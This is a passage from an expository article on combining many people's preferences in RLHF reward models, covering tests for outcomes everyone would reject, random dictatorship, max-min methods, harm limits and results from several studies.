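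A reward model that learns its own features can still lose a unanimous preference, as the small networks in Hollender and Kraiczy's proof do. But Hollender and Kraiczy fix the size of the network first and then choose responses on which it fails. A network with far more parameters than there are compared responses may be able to give each of those responses its own reward, which would preserve unanimous preferences among them if people compare all pairs equally often. It would still have to extrapolate to new responses, and these theorems don't establish how a large network does so.

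Exact unanimity is also rare in a large population. If each person independently has a 95 per cent chance of preferring a to b, five people will all prefer a 77 per cent of the time, but a hundred people will do so 0.6 per cent of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation then means that a response can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

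Nasipuri and colleagues looked for reversals in real rankings from the Habermas Machine dataset, in which each person in a group of five ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 groups at a time and used a separate pretrained model to turn each statement into 768 fixed features. A linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.24 per cent of the unanimous preferences and 22.7 per cent of the other majority preferences. Their method, using only its weights, reversed 0.44 and 1.7 per cent, so most of the reversals were avoidable with the same features.

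These figures come from the same pairs the researchers used to fit the rewards, so they don't show how either method would treat new statements. The features were also fixed, and unanimity meant agreement among only five people. None of these papers tests a deployed reward model, so it is unknown how often such models contradict a preference that everyone shares.

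## Testing a combined objective and choosing a remedy

An organiser can test for these failures before an optimiser acts on the combined score. The tests require separate utilities for each person, or for each group if individual answers are too noisy, and a list of outcomes to compare. The list should include outcomes that a strong optimiser would select, such as the hundred highest-scoring responses in a sample of a million, because overrated outcomes are concentrated among the highest scores.

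### Searching for a lottery that everyone prefers

To test for unanimous rejection, let y be the outcome that the combined objective selects. We look for a lottery that gives each listed outcome x a probability p(x), and make e as large as possible while

p(x₁)uᵢ(x₁) + p(x₂)uᵢ(x₂) + … ≥ uᵢ(y) + e for every person i.

The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve even with thousands of people and outcomes. Choosing y for certain gives e = 0, so the best e is never negative. If the best e is positive, everyone prefers the lottery that achieves it to y.

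Suppose the options for Ann and Ben are A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and D (4, 4), and the minimum rule has selected D. The best lottery is a coin toss between A and B, which gives each of them 5, so e = 1. If C (6, 6) is added as an alternative to D, the best choice is C for certain, and e = 2. For the bland response that was worth 0.05 to each of ten groups, picking one of the groups' favourites at random gives e = 0.05.

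Whether e is positive doesn't depend on how each person's utilities are scaled, but the size of e does. If we double Ann's utilities in the first case, e rises from 1 to 1.33, but with either scale there is a lottery that both people prefer to D.

### The link to weighted sums

Every linear programme has a twin, called its dual, with the same best value. Here the dual looks for weights. Take any weights w that are non-negative and add up to 1, and calculate how far y's weighted sum falls below the highest one on the list. The smallest shortfall that any weights can achieve equals e:

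e = min over w of [max over x of (w₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + w₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + …)].

So e is above 0 exactly when y doesn't maximise any weighted sum with non-negative weights. If y has the highest weighted sum for some weights, no lottery can be preferred by everyone, because such a lottery would have a higher weighted sum. The converse follows from von Neumann's theorem on zero-sum games. For D, the weighted sum is 4 whatever the weights, while the better of A and B always scores at least 5. The smallest shortfall is 1, at equal weights, which matches the value of e.

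*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) traces this exact correspondence to the economist Menahem Yaari. The correspondence requires the possible combinations of utilities to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible combinations is also possible. Allowing lotteries over outcomes guarantees this.

The test misses outcomes that could be improved for some people without making anyone else worse off. Suppose another option gives Ann 10 and Ben 3. A still passes with e = 0, because it ties for the highest weighted sum when Ann has all the weight. A second linear programme can find such cases by maximising the total gain, subject to nobody losing. Che and colleagues show that an outcome passes both tests exactly when it can be chosen by maximising a series of weighted sums, where each sum breaks the ties left by the one before and the last gives everyone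 a positive weight. When the choice is among a finite list of options and lotteries over them, a single sum with positive weights for everyone is enough.

### Testing many decisions together

An AI model's answers can each pass the test even when the full set of answers fails it. Suppose a chatbot gets two kinds of request equally often. On the first kind it can add detail, which is worth 3 to Ann and −1 to Ben. On the second it can add a joke, which is worth −1 to Ann and 3 to Ben. If it adds neither, each decision passes, because changing it would help one person and hurt the other. But adding both would raise each person's utility by an average of 1 per request.

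This is because leaving out the detail maximises a weighted sum only if Ben's weight is at least three times Ann's, and leaving out the joke does so only if Ann's weight is at least three times Ben's. The organiser should therefore compare whole policies, using each person's average utility over a realistic mix of questions.

Errors in the data can distort e in both directions. The linear programme selects the lottery that looks best, so it tends to overestimate the gains, but one mistakenly low rating among a thousand people can hide a real improvement. A sensible check is to find the lottery with half of the answers and measure its gains with the other half. If e is 0, nothing on the list is better for everyone, but something missing from it might be. If people's utilities rest on conflicting beliefs about what the outcomes would lead to, their agreement on the lottery may be spurious.

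### Comparing the outcome with people's thresholds

We can use the same programme to test for outcomes that are acceptable to nobody. If we replace uᵢ(y) with each person's threshold, e becomes the largest margin by which a lottery can exceed every threshold in expectation. When Ann and Ben both set their thresholds at 7, the best choice is C and the margin is −1, so they would need new options. If people apply their thresholds to the final outcome rather than to expected utility, we have to check each outcome separately.

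In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected judgements of this kind from 20 people in Malaysia. The prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work. For each of 107 prompts, three people marked each of three model-written responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses had majority support, so selecting a single winner would discard a response that most of the judges accepted.

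| Response | Prompts on which it was the single winner | Prompts on which a majority accepted it | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 | 79 | 212 |
| Second | 36 | 80 | 220 |
| Third | 14 | 73 | 193 |

The first response leads clearly if we count winners, while the second leads narrowly on the other two counts. Responses tied for first place on 44 prompts, so the tie-breaking method may explain part of the first response's lead.

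The 79 per cent is weaker evidence of shared judgement than it seems. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If each rating had independently had a 65 per cent chance of being an acceptance, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study does show that an optimiser often has several widely accepted responses to choose from, which recording only a single winner hides. Only one prompt had no response with majority support, and participants rejected all three responses in only 6 of 321 cases. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so they couldn't measure how much of this information is lost in training.

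### Changing one choice at a time

An outcome that passes these tests may still have won because of a choice that nobody defended. We can check this by varying the choices one at a time and seeing whether the winner changes.

| What we vary | A case in which the winner changes | What the change reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Without C, the sum selects A or B and the minimum selects D | The result depends on a judgement about inequality, which more data can't settle |
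| The scale | C wins at equal weights, but A wins if Ann counts double | The result depends on how we compare people |
| The list of options | The Indian restaurant wins when the Chinese one's two floors count separately | The score depends on which rivals somebody listed |
| The sampled comparisons | A response loses first place when a third one makes up 4 per cent of the sample instead of 2 | The score partly reflects how the company collected its data |

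To vary the rule, we can lower the parameter of a power mean from 1, which gives the ordinary average, towards minus infinity, which gives the minimum. To test the scale, we can calculate how far the weights can move before the winner changes. With A, B and C available, C has the highest weighted sum as long as Ann's weight is between two thirds and one and a half times Ben's. If we start from equal weights, a small error in comparing their scales doesn't change the winner, but an error by a factor of two does. If everyone rejects an outcome, no choice of weights makes it win.

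Removing losing options and adding near-copies are the informative changes to the list. Before testing changes to the comparisons, it helps to fit the same reward model to two random halves of the data. If the two fits give different winners, there is too little data to judge the effect of the sampling plan.

### Comparing remedies on one example

Suppose 90 people share Ann's utilities for A, B and C, and 10 share Ben's. Maximising average utility selects A and leaves Ben's group with nothing. No alternative would be better for both groups, but many people would want a remedy. The last column of the table shows the largest gain a shared lottery could give everyone.

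| Method | Ann's group | Ben's group | Average | Possible gain for everyone (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| One person's favourite, drawn at random | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Highest average, with at least 3 for each group | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 0 |
| A separate outcome for each group | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 0 |

Giving each group its own outcome looks best, but it is possible only when the groups don't have to share one. All of these remedies except the random draw require estimates of each group's utilities, whereas Nash learning from human feedback and the ranking method of Ge and colleagues need only comparisons.

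### Maximising the worst group's utility

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward, and proposes maximising the utility of the worst-off group. The paper tests this method on the language models GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. In the example, the method selects C, which gives Ben's group as much utility as Ann's.

Maximising the minimum prevents a small group from losing everything to a large one, but it also lets a small gain for the worst-off group outweigh much larger losses to the others. Suppose one policy gives 99 people a utility of 10 each and one person 1, and another gives the 99 people 2 each and the one person 1.1. The method prefers the second policy, although the 99 people lose 792 in total and the one person gains only 0.1. The method also needs a common scale for the groups' levels of utility, and it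 protects only each group's average, so it doesn't help someone who is badly off in a group that is doing well overall. As with power means, the company should apply the minimum to each group's average utility over many responses, not to single responses.

### Random dictatorship and impact space

Random dictatorship picks one person at random and does what they want. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyse this rule and several others for an AI system that repeatedly chooses between two options. They assume that utilities are linear in the options' features. If α is the list of the first option's features minus the second's, a person with weights θₙ gains θₙ·α when the system picks the first option instead of the second, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

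A model with weights θ picks the first option with probability σ(θ·α), where σ is the logistic curve. Its impact is

ψ(θ) = average over all questions of α × (σ(θ·α) − 1/2).

Person n's average gain, compared with a system that tosses a coin on every question, is then θₙ·ψ(θ). This gain is nonlinear in the model's weights but linear in its impact, so optimising over impacts is easier.

In the chatbot example, α is (1, 0) when the question is whether to add detail and (0, 1) when it is whether to add a joke. Ann's weights are (3, −1) and Ben's are (−1, 3). A model that always adds both has an impact of (1/4, 1/4), which gives each of them 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

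The main theorem shows that the possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, here a square with corners at plus or minus 1/4. Each point inside corresponds to exactly one model, if we ignore weights that affect no question. Points on the edge require complete certainty about some answer, so training can approach them but not reach them. Maximising a weighted sum of utilities over this shape is a linear programme, even though the same problem is nonlinear in the model's weights.

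### What random dictatorship prevents and permits

A second theorem covers rules that decide each question separately, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call voting by issues. If a vote for an option never counts against it, and an option with everyone's vote always wins, then nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Only the direction of each vote counts, and utilities add up across questions, so an honest vote on every question is best. Majority voting is one such rule, and random dictatorship is equivalent to another.

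Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that these rules are "unanimous", meaning only that if everyone has identical preferences, the rule selects what they all like best. The theorem doesn't cover cases where people's preferences differ but they would all prefer the same alternative to the one selected. Majority voting is unanimous in this sense, yet in the earlier example of three voters who each cared most about a different issue, it selects DDD even though all three prefer RRR.

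Random dictatorship has the same weakness. In the chatbot example, Ann would add only detail and Ben only jokes. Letting one of them, drawn at random, decide gives both an average gain of 0, while adding both detail and jokes would give each 1/2. In the example of 100 people, both groups would prefer a lottery that picks A with a probability of 80 per cent and C otherwise, which gives them averages of 9.2 and 1.2.

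Random dictatorship can lose a share of the possible gain arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. The loss is typically worst when a few people have a strong preference and a large majority weakly prefer the opposite. If one person in a hundred gains 1,000 from an answer and the others each lose 1, the system gives that answer only 1 per cent of the time. On open-ended decisions, the rule also gives complete control to whoever is drawn, so it permits the outcome that Yudkowsky feared from a random fallback.

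Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, instead of holding the draw, a company can use a single model with the same average effect on everyone, as long as the required impact is inside the shape. If three quarters of people share Ann's preferences and one quarter share Ben's, the draw would add detail 75 per cent of the time and jokes 25 per cent of the time. A model with weights of about (1.10, −1.10) adds them at the same rates, because σ(1.10) is about 0.75.

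Ordinary training on pooled comparisons comes close to this. If each question is as common in training as in use, the fitted model has the same average impact as a system that answers each question by copying a randomly chosen labeller. That system is a random dictatorship when labellers always choose what they prefer and each has the same influence on every question. When their choices are noisy, a labeller can gain by exaggerating, because reporting a stronger preference makes their answers more consistent.

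This equivalence holds only if the model uses the fitted probabilities. If a company optimises harder, the model chooses the higher-scoring option nearly every time. This helps people whose preferences agree with the fitted weights and harms those whose preferences conflict with them.

Giving slightly more weight to one labeller's answers to one question could raise or lower the total utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that, at the pooled fit, the effects of such changes are zero only on average, whereas under the best possible weighting each effect would be zero.

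### Putting a limit on harm

A planner can also maximise the weighted sum while guaranteeing each person or group a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the result also maximises an ordinary weighted sum, with extra weight for those whose minimum would otherwise not be met. So if everyone starts with a positive weight, the result passes both tests for unanimous rejection. The extra weight also shows how much the original weighted sum falls, per unit, when the minimum is raised slightly.

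In the example of 100 people, guaranteeing Ben's group at least 3 leads the planner to choose an even chance of A or C. Moving from A to C gains this group 6 and lowers the overall average by 3, so each extra unit for the group lowers the average by 0.5. The planner is in effect counting each person in Ben's group six times as much as each person in Ann's. To guarantee the group more than 6, the planner has to mix C with B, and each extra unit then lowers the average by 1.25. A minimum of 7 for both groups is impossible.

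The minimum that the planner chooses determines which outcomes the limit rules out. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a planner can always ensure that nobody does worse than under coin tosses, because the planner can choose a system that tosses a coin on every question. That may be poor protection if the question is how to treat a burn. Another option is to let nobody lose more than, say, 5 per cent of the most they could gain. Rescaling a person's utilities changes the sum that the planner maximises, but it doesn't change either of these limits. Setting the minimum at the highest level that everyone can reach gives a form of max-min that breaks ties by choosing the largest sum.

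A limit for groups doesn't protect individuals within them, and a limit for individuals can make others much worse off when one person has unusual preferences. People may also misreport their preferences. If Ben's group said that C was worth 5 to them instead of 6, the planner would have to choose C 60 per cent of the time, and their real utility would rise from 3 to 3.6.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two variations. One allows a loss to a person if the gain to society is large enough relative to that loss. The other limits how far the average utility of everybody else may fall below a reference point, which reduces a person's relative weight when accommodating them would harm the rest. This limit could stop someone like Bob from outvoting hundreds of people by wanting only one thing, although the planner would have to choose the reference point.

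### Experiments in four domains

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the methods to real people's choices about who should get a kidney, where a charity should send food, whom to save in trolley problems and which chatbot response is better. They estimated each person's weights from that person's choices, using 5 to 20 features. The chatbot data covered 2,387 people.

For the chatbot responses, some people did worse than under coin tosses whether the system maximised average utility, used pooled training or followed random dictatorship. Limits on harm removed these cases but lowered average utility, and a small number of people accounted for most of the drop. When choices had almost no noise, utility varied least between people under random dictatorship in all four domains, with pooled training a "far second".

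The extreme losses that random dictatorship can cause didn't occur in any of the domains. People often wanted opposite things in the trolley problems and chatbot responses, but in the kidney and food choices they mostly agreed on the direction and differed in how much they cared.

The researchers also checked how stable their estimates were. The third column of the table shows how often a person's estimated weights predicted choices not used to estimate them. For the fourth, they split everyone's answers into random halves, estimated from each half how much each person's participation helps or harms each other person, and correlated the two sets of estimates. The last column shows how much utility the system would lose by treating preferences as linear in the original features when they curve.

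| Domain | People in the prediction test | Correct predictions | Correlation between halves | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 77 | 87.8% | 0.90 | 1.1% |
| Food donations | 19 | 79.5% | 0.46 | 0.9% |
| Trolley problems | 200 | 60.1% | 0.08 | 1.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 2,387 | 74.5% | 0.39 | 4.0% |

Assuming linear preferences did little damage, but only the kidney data supported reliable estimates of who harms whom. In the trolley problems, the average prediction error (log loss) was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from giving every choice a 50% probability. The estimated preferences in that domain are therefore a weak basis for choosing between remedies.

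The scale of each person's weights is also uncertain. Fitting each person's choices separately gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently, so a careful respondent counts for more in the sum than a careless one who feels just as strongly. The researchers also calculated gains and losses from these weights, so the results don't show whether anyone would feel harmed by the system's decisions.

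### Keeping groups separate during training

Pooled training loses information about which preferences belong together. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested a remedy on 60 simulated raters. They programmed 20 raters to prefer concise responses, 20 to prefer detailed ones and 20 to prefer technical ones, and generated 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. They then sorted the data into three clusters without using the group labels and trained a separate reward model on each cluster.

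| | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The percentages show how often the reward model agreed with the raters. The single model agreed less often than a coin toss would, so much of the improvement comes from a very poor starting point. The clustering also used the length of the responses that raters preferred, which was one of the main differences programmed into the groups, so real groups may be harder to find.

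Gopinadh and colleagues call group 1 the majority and the other two groups minorities, but all three were the same size, so the experiment can't show that a larger group outweighs a smaller one. With separate models, group 1 went from best served to worst served.

They didn't train a language model with these rewards. A chatbot could use them to give short answers to people who want them and technical answers to others. A hospital with one kidney can give it to only one patient, so it would still have to combine the groups' separate rewards by one of the other methods.
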